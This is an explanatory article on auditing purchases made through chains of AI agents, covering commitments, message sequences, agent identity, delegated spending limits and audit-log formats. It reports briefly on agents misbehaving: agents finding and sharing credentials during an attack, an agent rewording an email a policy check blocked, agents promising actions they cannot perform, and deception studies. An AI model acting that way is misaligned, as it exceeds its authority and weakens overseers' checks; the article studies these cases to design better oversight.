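| C(A, user, A places the order, the total is at most €500) | A's assistant accepted the user's instruction | The total was €5,000, so A broke it |
| C(B, A, A orders ten parts, B buys ten at no more than €500 each) | B's agent accepted A's order | B bought ten at €500 each, so B kept it |
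| C(C, B, B requests a payment, C charges exactly that amount) | C's tool accepted B's request | C charged €5,000, so C kept it |

The messages between the companies contain only the second and third commitments, and the debtor kept both. The broken commitment came from the user's conversation with A's assistant. An auditor will find it only if A stored that conversation and everyone agrees that an agent makes a commitment when it accepts an instruction.

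Other breaches would be visible in the messages. If B's agent had bought ten parts at €600 each, its payment request for €6,000 would contradict the second commitment, and A could prove it without seeing inside B. If B had taken the money and bought nothing, the log would show a commitment that B had not discharged. But a commitment without a deadline is very hard to prove broken. A's order had no delivery date, so B could always answer that it was about to buy.

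A's message may also have committed the user. *Empty Commitments* (2026) notes that research on commitments separates what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. By ordering at up to €500 each, A's assistant appeared to commit the user to as much as €5,000. Whether the user is bound by that depends on the authority they gave the assistant.

The same paper examines language-model agents that promise things they cannot do as deployed. B's agent might promise to reorder if the price falls overnight, although nothing will start the agent again before morning. Under FIPA's definitions, an auditor would have to ask whether the agent sincerely intended to reorder. Under Singh's, the promise is fully binding, and B has broken it once the price falls and no order follows. To check this, the auditor needs a record of the price, which the message log probably lacks.

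The main drawback of commitments is that somebody has to write down which message creates which commitment, and the companies have to agree on it. Few have done so. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) faults current approaches for specifying meaning only informally. For a purchase with a few message types, the list would be short, and the companies could attach it to their contract.

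### Checking the sequence: the contract net

A simpler check ignores the content and looks only at which message followed which. The contract net, an early protocol for awarding work by tender, shows how. A manager calls for proposals, contractors bid or decline, the manager accepts or rejects each bid, and the winner reports the outcome. FIPA's library has an act for every step, with "cfp" for the call for proposals. If A's assistant is the manager and B's agent the only contractor, the rules come to this, leaving aside cancellations and messages that an agent could not understand:

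| Last message | Permitted next message | Who may send it |
|---|---|---|
| None | cfp | A |
| cfp | propose or refuse | B |
| propose | accept-proposal or reject-proposal | A |
| accept-proposal | inform (with the result) or failure | B |
| refuse, reject-proposal, inform or failure | None, the exchange is over | – |

A program can check a log against this table and stop at the first message that breaks a rule. If B reports a finished purchase right after its own proposal, the program flags the report because the log contains no acceptance from A. Either B acted too early or the acceptance is missing from the log, and A's copy may show which. The program needs only each message's label, sender and exchange identifier, so it doesn't have to interpret any sentences.

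The disputed order would have passed. A calls for ten parts at up to €500 each, B proposes ten at €500, A accepts, and B reports the purchase. In the contract net, though, B makes its proposal before anyone spends money. If that proposal had to state a total, A's assistant could have compared €5,000 with the user's €500, which it had no chance to do in the real exchange. The assistant might have missed the error again, since it had written "each" itself, but an ordinary program that compared the two numbers would have caught it.

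Fixed sequences can also be too strict. If B ships the parts before the acceptance arrives and A is happy with that, the sequence check reports a violation even though nobody was harmed. *The Civilization Framework* also describes commitment machines, which avoid this problem by specifying what each side owes instead of the order of the messages. An exchange passes if both sides eventually do what they owe. The sequence check is much easier to build, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an auditor's time. Companies should probably start with the sequence check, then add commitments for money and delivery.

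### Free text, typed fields and negotiated documents

Commitments and sequence rules both depend on what the messages contain, and companies have three main ways to write the payload.

| | Free text | Typed fields | Protocol documents (Agora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything | What the designers foresaw | Anything, with free text as a fallback |
| Work before the first message | None | Developers agree on the fields and build them | The agents negotiate a document |
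| What a program can check | The sequence and the sender | Values against limits, even before a payment | The same as typed fields, when the message follows a document |
| A typical failure | A word changes or goes missing | Each side defines a field differently | A vague document affects every message that uses it |

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that agents which communicate in free text can negotiate meaning and clear up ambiguity as they go. Free text can also express requests that no order form anticipated, such as wanting the parts "before Friday, unless the blue ones are cheaper". The drawback, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), is that the meaning is then held inside the models, where nobody can verify it.

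Even with typed fields, the companies still have to define each field in the same way. If A assumes that `maxTotal` includes tax and delivery and B assumes that it doesn't, both will pass their own checks and the user will pay too much. Shared identifiers remove some of this doubt. In *G2CP* (2026), agents exchange operations on a common graph of facts, so they use the same identifier for an item and don't have to guess what "the part" means. That works only when the agents share a graph, which two competing companies may not want to do.

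Standard fields also take work to agree on, and they cover a narrow domain. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) give the example of open banking, whose fixed data format is easy for developers to adopt but useless outside banking. They designed Agora to get some of the benefits of fixed formats without waiting for a standards body.

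In Agora, agents that expect to exchange many similar messages first negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the fields and what they mean. Each later message carries the document's hash, the content, and a list of places to download the document from. The receiver checks that the download matches the hash. At first it can answer with a language model, and if the messages keep coming, it can have the model write a small program to handle them. The agents use ordinary language for one-off requests and when the program fails.

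Marro and colleagues tried this with a tour-booking agent that asked a weather agent for forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, the two agreed that a request would contain a location and a date, and that the reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rain in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating the protocol and writing the programs cost $0.043 in model calls, against $0.020 for an average exchange in ordinary language, so the protocol paid for itself by the third use. In a larger trial, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to a network with 15 service agents, which cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. These figures don't show how often the agents misunderstood each other.

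The hash is the most useful part of Agora for an auditor. It fixes the exact text of the definitions that a message referred to, so B cannot later substitute a document that defines `maxPrice` differently. Somebody still has to keep a copy of the document, because Agora leaves storage to the agents and nobody can recover a lost document from its hash.

Agora has two weaknesses that matter more for audits than for exchanging weather forecasts. First, two agents could agree on a field described as "the maximum price in euros" without specifying whether it means the price of each item or the total. Every later order would then be ambiguous, even though the document's hash was valid. A person who read the document might notice this, but Agora's low cost comes from having no person involved, and an hour of a lawyer's time would cancel the savings from thousands of messages. Second, agents fall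 back on ordinary language for rare requests and unexpected failures. These cases are the most likely to end in a dispute, so the records may be less clear for disputed transactions than for routine ones.

Typed fields are worth the effort for the quantity, total limit, currency and deadline of a purchase between two known companies, with free text for anything else. Agora suits a company that deals with many partners and has no common format, provided that a person approves any document that covers payments.

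### Reading free text after the event

A good reply to all this is that language models can now read the free text afterwards. An auditor could give a model the user's request and A's message and ask whether they match, and a capable model would very likely detect that "in total" had become "each". The old languages were designed on the assumption that a machine could not interpret a sentence, which is no longer true. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the categories of speech act theory to free-form dialogue between language-model agents in Among Us, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. KQML required such labels in advance, but an auditor can now add them later.

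This is a strong argument against forcing every message into a rigid format, but it is weaker for payments. A program that reads a number can stop a charge before it goes through, whereas a model that reads the log a week later is too late. The model may also interpret the text differently from B's agent, and a second model may disagree with both. If A and B each use a model to interpret the message in a dispute, someone still has to decide between them. No model can check A's message against the user's request if A did not keep that request.

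The companies can also combine the two approaches. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each agent's text with a structured object extracted from it, and the agents judge agreement on the object, not the text. Similarly, when the user first makes the request, A could extract a limit of €500 and the basis "total", show both to the user, and store them with the original words. A program could then check every later message against the stored limit. The extraction can go wrong just as A's message did, but the user could correct it before A sent the order, and an auditor could compare the user's words with the extracted fields.

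## Recording who each agent is and on whose authority it acts

A stored limit of €500 in total helps an auditor only if the record also shows who set it and which agents had to obey it. C's log might show nothing about who sent the payment request except that the sender presented a valid API key, a secret string that gives access to a service. "Who made this request?" has at least four correct answers, and an auditor may need all of them.

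| What a record can identify | In the disputed order | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The version of A's assistant and the model it runs on | Check whether other copies make the same mistake |
| Instance | The running copy that handled this user's request | Find the conversation in which "in total" became "each" |
| Operator | Company A | Ask for records and assign responsibility |
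| Principal | The user | Compare the purchase with what the user allowed |

Existing systems often fail to distinguish a program from its running copies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that working groups of the IETF, which develops the internet's core standards, discussed this problem with OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. The problem does more harm with agents than with older programs. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, warns that an agent may exist for only a few seconds and that its operator can run thousands of copies. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities while its permissions stay the same.

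*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information about the system to that ID. It compares this to an aircraft's ID, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. An investigator could use the ID to find out whom to contact about an incident or who can shut down a malfunctioning agent.

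A could still give two different programs the same ID. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model, which other systems check at every critical operation. If A changed the code the night before the order, the check would reveal it. Changes to the model are harder to detect, because A may rent it from another company and have no way to confirm that the provider hasn't changed it.

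### When an agent borrows a person's credentials

People commonly skip all this and give the agent their own password, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on agent identity. Suppose the user had given A's assistant the password to their account at a parts shop. The shop's log would show an ordinary purchase by the user. If the user disputed it, the shop couldn't tell whether the assistant had made a mistake, the user had changed their mind, or a thief had the password. A's log might show which of these had happened, but the shop couldn't know that A was involved.

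Programs have a similar problem with bearer tokens, which are credentials that work for whoever holds them. NIST notes that companies often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Biometric Update reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. A log that identifies callers only by their credentials would attribute the agents' actions to the credentials' owners.

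One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the caller also signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

Borrowed credentials give an agent too much authority as well. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent may make payments at all from whether its principal may spend from a particular account. C should check both for every payment. If it checks only whether the agent may make payments, another of B's customers could trick B's agent into charging this user's card, a problem security engineers call the confused deputy. If the agent instead inherits all of the user's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gets them too. C should approve only what both the agent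 and the user may do, and its record should name both.

### Tokens that name the person and the agent

OAuth offers a way to do this. A user logs in at an authorisation server, which issues the agent a token with limited permissions, so the agent never needs the password. Under an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693), a program can hand in one token and receive another for the next service. If the new token names only the user, the agent is impersonating the user, and the next service's log has the same gap as before. Alternatively, the server can add an "act" claim, a field that names the agent:

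```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company-a.example",
  "sub": "user-318",
  "aud": "https://agents.company-b.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "act": { "sub": "a-assistant-7f2" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `sub` is the user and `aud` is the service that should accept it. If B's agent later exchanges this token for one that C accepts, the new token's `act` claim can name B's agent and contain the old `act` claim. C's log then holds the sequence from the user through A's assistant to B's agent. Under the standard, the earlier agents are listed for information only, and C must base its decision on the current agent.

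The token above lets B create an order but contains no spending limit. NIST points to two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry detailed permissions, which could include an amount, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) combine these ideas in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that records what the user has delegated. They also propose translating a user's plain-language instructions into permissions a program can enforce. This would have helped with the order if the translation had kept the words "in total".

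### Identifying the program and the company behind it

The "act" claim is only as reliable as the server's knowledge of which agent it is dealing with. Inside a company, SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, supplies that knowledge. After other software checks where and how a program is running, the program gets a short-lived credential and an identifier such as `spiffe://company-b.example/purchasing`. Ten copies of B's agent may share one identifier, so B has to give each copy its own so that an auditor can tell them apart. The IETF's WIMSE group is extending this kind of identity to programs that work across several systems.

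Decentralised identifiers, which ANP also uses, do not require the holder to have an account with a central provider. Other parties can issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, a trade registry could certify that a certain key belongs to company B. AGNTCY's *Identity* applies such credentials to agents, MCP servers and whole multi-agent systems.

A2A's signed Agent Cards help A confirm that it has found B's agent. They give B no information about A's assistant, because cards describe only servers.

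| Mechanism | Software | Instance | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Name and version | No | Yes | No |
| SPIFFE | Usually | If each copy has its own identifier | Through the domain in the identifier | No |
| OAuth token with "act" | If the issuer includes it | If the issuer includes it | Often, through the issuer | Yes |
| Verifiable credential | If the issuer certifies it | If the issuer certifies it | If the issuer certifies it | If the issuer certifies it |

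Opinions differ on whether to extend the older standards or replace them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML, another login standard, fundamentally inadequate for multi-agent systems. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, asked NIST to test credential-based delegation against OAuth. But most respondents to NIST want to build on existing standards, according to NIST's Ryan Galluzzo in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. For companies that already use OAuth and SPIFFE, extending them is probably the sensible choice, because new credentials would not solve the hardest part of the problem. A signature can prove that the same key signed two messages, but someone still has to establish that the key belongs to company B. Reece concludes that no mechanism can remove this step at first contact,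 though two companies need to do it only once.

### Authority may shrink but never grow

When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on no more authority than it has. If $P_0$ is the set of actions the user permits, and $P_k$ is the set that remains after the $k$-th handoff, then

$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq P_n$$

The last agent may then take only actions that the user permitted. A's assistant may lower the limit from €500 to €400 or rule out a supplier, but it may not raise the limit to €5,000.

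Ordinary bearer tokens do not let C check this for itself. Suppose B's agent exchanges its token for a new one that permits a €5,000 payment. C can verify the issuer's signature on the new token, but it never sees the old one, so it cannot know whether the limit used to be €500. C has to trust the issuer to have compared the two tokens and to have correctly named the user who started the chain. Even a complete list of nested "act" claims shows only who took part, not what each was allowed to do.

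If C asked A's server before each payment, every payment would wait for that server and fail whenever it was down, and A would learn when and where its agents used their authority. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a company independently check such a chain from another organisation while also supporting revocation and a combined audit. His document is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and it lists requirements without proposing a solution. But NIST seems to see the same gap. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority and how systems should handle delegation.

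### The disputed order with a signed limit

One possible design replaces the single token with a chain of signed grants. The user's phone signs the first grant, which allows A's assistant to buy ten parts once, before Friday, for at most €500 in total. The grant includes the assistant's public key. To pass the job on, the assistant signs a second grant that names B's agent and contains the hash of the first, then sends both grants to B.

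Suppose the assistant makes its usual mistake and writes "€500 each" in the second grant. An ordinary program at B, with no language model involved, checks that:

1. The user's signature on the first grant is valid.
2. The key that signed the second grant is the one named in the first.
3. The second grant stays within the first.

The third check fails because $10 \times €500 = €5{,}000$, which is more than €500. B refuses the order, the A2A task ends as "rejected", and C never receives a payment request.

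The assistant could also copy the limit correctly into the second grant and write "each" only in its message. B's agent might then follow the message and try to pay €5,000.

| Where "each" appears | Who refuses | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| In A's grant to B | B, when the order arrives | A and B hold both grants and the refusal. C holds nothing |
| Only in A's message | B, before it requests payment | B holds both grants, the message and the blocked payment |
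| Only in A's message, and B skips its check | C, if it requires the grants with each payment | C holds both grants, the €5,000 request and its refusal |

In every case, the user's signed limit is kept outside A, so an auditor no longer depends on A's copy of the conversation. B can show that the user allowed €500 in total and that A's assistant asked for something else. But B needs to get the user's public key from someone other than A, or A could invent a user and sign the first grant itself.

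The design still has several weak points. If A had shown the user "€500 each" at the start and the user had approved it, every check would have passed. As Reece notes, a signature can show what someone approved but not whether they understood it.

B's agent could also split the purchase into ten payments of €500. Each payment is within the limit on its own, so C has to add up the payments made under the same grant. If B used two payment companies, neither would see the total. The simplest solution is to name a single payment company in the grant and have it track the total.

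An agent may also accept a grant after the user has withdrawn it. If the user withdraws the grant at noon and C updates its list of withdrawn grants every hour, C may still accept a payment at 12:30. Reece would have C refuse payments when its list is older than an agreed limit. A shorter limit protects the user better but blocks more valid payments when updates fail.

For large payments, the first grant could also require a person's approval at the time of payment. Under Reece's requirements, later agents could make this condition stricter but never remove it, and each approval would cover only one payment of a specific amount to a specific recipient. A company that didn't recognise the condition would have to refuse. An A2A extension would be a poor place for the condition, since agents should ignore extensions they don't support. Too many approval requests would defeat the purpose, however.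 NIST warns that users who get constant prompts learn to click "allow" without reading.

A's assistant could bypass all of these checks if it also had the user's card number. It could buy the parts directly, and the chain of grants would not record the purchase. A should therefore prevent the assistant from accessing the user's own credentials.

### NIST's ten design tenets

On 27 October 2026, Booth and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets for companies and consumer services that use agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they require together:

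- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do is separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident trail records its actions, and the agent cannot alter that trail.

In the example, separating permission from decision saves the user's money. The model at B can decide to spend €5,000, but a program it does not control compares that amount with the limit. The tenets are meant to work together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), separate policy and deterministic access decisions all at once.

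NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example designs. Until then, the tenets are more useful as questions for a vendor than as a standard a product can meet. A buyer could ask, for instance, whether the agent can write to its own log.

### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

Disputes can arise when a shop and an agent's operator have no agreed way to identify the agent. In 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, from buying on its site, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. Amazon complained that Meta had never requested access, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads.

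Meta's answer addresses the risk that the model leaks a password, but Amazon still cannot tell Muse from the customer. If a customer disputed a purchase, Amazon's records would show the customer's account and little else. Meta might have a log of what Muse did, but Amazon would need to know that Muse was involved before asking for the log.

Amazon's terms now require agents to include a short text in their web requests, and Muse does not send one. Amazon could use the text to tell that an agent was present, but anyone could copy it, and it would not show what the customer had authorised. A stronger option is Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests to prove which agent it is and who operates it. Showing what the customer had authorised would still require a separate grant.

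Better technology may not settle the dispute, because the two companies' interests differ. As Flanagan points out, an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some existing business models. A shop might therefore identify agents to block them, and an operator that expects this has a reason to hide its agent. Identification will probably spread only if shops give identified agents better access than hidden ones.

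### The privacy cost, and graduated identification

The case for identifying agents is strongest when money is at stake. If an agent overspends, who bears the loss depends on what each party authorised. Chan and colleagues also consider IDs most warranted where AI systems can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions.

Identification can also expose the people who use agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the full instruction would learn much more than one that saw only the visit to its website. Several services that received the same identifier for the user could combine what they knew. She also notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

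Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Tools for Humanity, which runs the World ID system for proving that someone is human, have proposed matching the level of identification to the risk. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes four such levels.

| Level | What the site can recognise | A suitable use in the parts example |
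|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Looking up prices |
| Session | Requests from one agent instance in one session | Asking for a quote |
| Account | The same user across sessions | Placing an order |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, for example through a government ID | Opening a large line of credit |

Sites would report abusive users to the agent's operator, which would have to act against them, so a site could avoid blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Both companies have a commercial interest in the plan, since Cloudflare sells tools for managing automated traffic and World ID is one of the credentials that would meet the highest level. They have given no timetable.

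The approach seems right for the disputed order. B needs to know that a real customer of A set the €500 limit, but it does not need the customer's name. A could give each order its own pseudonym and use it in every grant for that order. B and C could then confirm that the principal stayed the same throughout, but could not link the purchase to the customer's other orders. A would keep a record of which customer the pseudonym refers to, and reveal it to an auditor in a dispute. But a new pseudonym for every order would also let a dishonest customer hide past misconduct from B, so B might reasonably insist on a stable one for expensive purchases.

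## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

B and C can tell from a pseudonym which customer they are dealing with, but not what that customer allowed, so the companies also have to record the customer's permissions. A company can decide what to log by looking at what its software already produces or by starting from an auditor's questions. The second approach takes longer, but it reveals which fields the auditor would need that nobody has stored.

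### From an auditor's questions to fields

Nian and colleagues ask for records only of actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs. *EP Architecture* (2026), a draft posted to the IETF in July, describes what an auditor, insurer or regulator may want to know about a specific action months later, including who acted, under which delegation and policy, and with whose approval. It also treats ordinary logs as sufficient for a system inside one trusted organisation if nobody outside will ever need the evidence. The disputed order crosses three companies, so ordinary logs are not enough for it.

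| Question | Fields that answer it | Who can record them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user allow? | Amount, currency, whether the limit covers one part or the whole order, expiry | A |
| What did A ask for? | The message as sent, with its ID and time | A and B |
| What did B check before paying? | The amount requested, the limit applied, the result | B |
| Did anyone approve the payment? | The approver, the sum they saw, the time | Whoever ran the approval screen |
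| Did earlier attempts fail? | Each refusal and retry, with the reason | B and C |
| What did C charge? | Amount, currency, payer, payment reference | C |
| Which software acted? | Agent ID, agent version, model | Each company, for its own agent |

The approval row needs an entry even when no approval took place. If B's log contains no approval, either nobody approved the payment or somebody did and B failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. B could write "approval not required" whenever its agent skips that step, which adds one short entry per order.

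Failed attempts are worth recording because they affect how an auditor should interpret a later success. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's email. The agent rewrote the email, got a person's approval and sent it. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

### Why a missing field can't be made up for

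Nian and colleagues turn this into a proposition about log design. Take a rule $\pi$, and let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide whether anyone broke it. Let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could help with the decision (there must be at least one), and let $\hat F(s; L)$ be the fields that the log $L$ holds for step $s$. Then:

$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is absent from } \hat F(s; L) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi(L) = \bot$$

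The symbol $\bot$ means "undecidable from this record". The condition does not depend on the number of log entries, so adding more entries of the same kind cannot help decide the question.

In the disputed order, the rule is that the total charge must not exceed the user's total limit. It needs two fields, the charge and the limit. Suppose that A kept its message to B but not the user's own words, and consider two possible histories:

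- The user allowed €500 in total, and A's assistant wrongly wrote "up to €500 each".
- The user allowed €5,000 in total, and A's assistant reasonably wrote "up to €500 each" for ten parts.

The companies exchange the same messages, payments and confirmations in both histories, so the three logs are the same too. But the purchase broke the rule in the first history and complied with it in the second. Any program that reads the logs must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding entries about response times or network traffic would not help, however many there were. Recording A's limit of €500 for the whole order would help, because it would show that the €5,000 purchase broke the rule.

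Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it is useful because a company can apply it before the first order arrives. A can write down the rules it expects to be held to, list the fields each rule needs, and check whether its log format includes them, even while the log is empty.

Read literally, the proposition gives the wrong result for some combined rules, such as "no charge without approval, and no charge above the limit". If the log shows that nobody approved a charge, an auditor can call it a violation even if the limit is missing. But the proposition makes the rule undecidable because a required field is absent. Splitting such rules into single conditions before listing the fields avoids this problem.

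A recorded field can still be wrong, so A should also keep the user's original words to check it against.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single JSON format for the logs of any agent. It is a draft by a single author at a company called CyberSecAI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is named on the first page, but it lets anyone post drafts and has not adopted this one. The current version, revision 01 of August 2026, expires in February 2027. Companies can use its fields, but a vendor that claims to comply with "the IETF audit standard" because it follows this draft is overselling.

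Every record must contain twelve fields.

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record | `record_id`, `timestamp` |
| Identify the agent | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` |
| Describe the event | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome`, `record_phase` |
| Place it in a sequence | `session_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |

The trust level runs from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, for one with full mutual authentication and continuous monitoring. The `prev_hash` field links each record to the one before it in a hash chain. The outcome must be "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated", and the action type must be one of seven allowed values.

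| Action type | An example from the order |
|---|---|
| `tool_call` | B's agent calls C's payment tool |
| `tool_response` | C's tool confirms the charge |
| `decision` | B's software checks a payment against the limit |
| `delegation` | A's assistant hands the purchase to B's agent |
| `escalation` | B's agent refers a payment to a person |
| `error` | The connection to C breaks |
| `lifecycle` | B's agent starts or stops |

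Fixed types let an auditor search several vendors' logs in the same way. For example, every handoff has the type `delegation`, whatever each vendor calls it internally.

The format is weaker on content. None of the twelve fields or the optional ones names the principal, so "on behalf of the user" has to go into `action_detail`, along with the amount and the limit. The optional `cost_estimate` field seems meant for the cost of running the agent rather than the €5,000, since its suggested sub-costs are computing, API calls and tokens. The draft's general rule is that `action_detail` must hold at least one field relevant to the action type, so a company could fill in all twelve fields of every record and still be unable to check whether the rule the user cares about was followed. The company should add its own list of required details for payments.

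The model's name is optional too, and an A2A Agent Card has no field for it, so A and B should require `model_id` in their own logs. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether the word "each" came from the model A uses now.

### Records written before and after an action

The main addition in revision 01 is the `record_phase` field, which shows when a record was written relative to the action. Under the first version, a company could log everything afterwards and still comply, but such a log gave no evidence that any check had come before the payment. Two shortened records from B, with invented details in `action_detail`, show the difference.

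B's software writes the first record before it calls C:

```json
{
  "record_id": "3b0c6a52-7f0e-4c1d-9a55-2f6f0d1c8e01",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-09T10:14:02.311Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:purchasing-3.company-b.example",
  "agent_version": "2.1.0",
  "session_id": "c58d1e7a-02b4-4f6b-8d13-6a9e4b7f2c10",
  "action_type": "decision",
  "action_detail": {
    "proposed": "payment", "order": "0417",
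    "amount": 5000, "currency": "EUR",
    "limit": 500, "limit_basis": "each", "quantity": 10
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "parent_record_id": "91d4f0b3-5c27-4e88-b6a1-0e3d7c5a9f42",
  "prev_hash": "4e1f...",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution"
}
```

It writes the second once C has answered:

```json
{
  "record_id": "e72a9d14-6b38-4a05-9c7f-1d5b8e0f3a66",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-09T10:14:03.870Z",
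  "agent_id": "urn:agent:purchasing-3.company-b.example",
  "agent_version": "2.1.0",
  "session_id": "c58d1e7a-02b4-4f6b-8d13-6a9e4b7f2c10",
  "action_type": "tool_response",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool": "company-c/charge", "order": "0417",
    "amount": 5000, "currency": "EUR",
    "payment_reference": "c-88120"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "parent_record_id": "3b0c6a52-7f0e-4c1d-9a55-2f6f0d1c8e01",
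  "prev_hash": "b03a...",
  "record_phase": "post_execution"
}
```

"Success" in the first record means that B's check allowed the payment to go ahead, while in the second it means that the payment went through. An auditor who just counts successes will count the one payment twice.

The first record also explains B's behaviour. B's software multiplied €500 by ten, got €5,000 and found the payment within the limit. Neither record contains the user's total, because A never sent it. If A had passed on the user's signed limit, the first record would have ended in "denied". Under the draft, B would have to write that denial before the point at which the payment would have run. It would also have to invent a reason code, since the draft's standard list includes sanctions hits and replayed requests but no exceeded spending limit. (An exceeded limit does appear, as an example of a code that companies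 might define for themselves.)

Writing first also helps when software crashes. If B records a payment only afterwards and its system crashes in between, its log contains no trace of the €5,000. If B writes first and then crashes, its log holds an authorised payment with no result, so an auditor knows to ask C whether the charge went through. The auditor should ask the same after a "timeout", because C may have charged the user before the connection broke. Writing first requires an extra write before each action, and B should probably hold up payments when its log is unavailable. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the system.

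Sharif goes too far in claiming that a prior "denied" record proves the software rejected the action. B could write "denied" and pay anyway, and only C's log would show the payment. B could also write the record an hour later with a false time and phase, which would break the draft's rules but produce a record that looks correct. The optional `external_timestamp` field, which holds a token from an independent time-stamping service, is a partial remedy. If the token is older than C's charge, the record came first. Alternatively, a gateway could write the record, in which case the draft requires a field that names the gateway.

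### An architecture for records from several companies

Sharif's draft is mostly about one agent's log, while *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from the chain of agents. In one example, which is close to the disputed order, a user asks their agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent to an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Without linked records, the user can't show which of the three agents was at fault or know whom to ask for a refund.

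In this design, the user's side, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, so nobody has to rely on a single observer. The design uses four types of record.

| Record type | What it captures | In the disputed order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, and conversation between agents | The user's "€500 in total", and A's message to B |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and within which limits | A's assistant authorises B's agent to buy ten parts |
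| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, with the old state, the new state and the cause | The user approves a purchase, or withdraws the approval |
| Action | An event at the point where it took effect | C charges €5,000 |

The interaction record keeps the user's request as separate evidence, so an auditor can now determine the limit. The authorization records show what an agent was allowed to do at any given minute. If the user had withdrawn the order at noon, the auditor could tell whether C made the charge before or after that. Services record the request as they received it, not as the agent reported it, so C's record would show €5,000 even if B's agent claimed to have asked for less.

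Each request carries an audit context that links the records. The context contains a trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event, and the identities of the agent and the person it acts for. Companies could put it in HTTP headers or an access token.

Records can also include two optional items, an attestation and a receipt. An attestation is signed evidence of where a record came from. At its strongest, it also covers which software was running and how it was configured. A's attestation could show that an unmodified copy of the assistant wrote the order, which would rule out tampering but not show whether "each" was right. If no such evidence is available, the record can include a note that it is missing. A receipt comes from a transparency log, which is an append-only list, and proves that the record existed when the log accepted it.

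The sample records in the draft would fail the user's test. The sample action record, for a calendar entry, includes the service and the operation but not the operation's inputs. A record of C's action in the same form would show that C had charged the user at B's request, but not the amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their fields placeholders, so this is easy to fix now, but it would be harder once companies had built software around the format.

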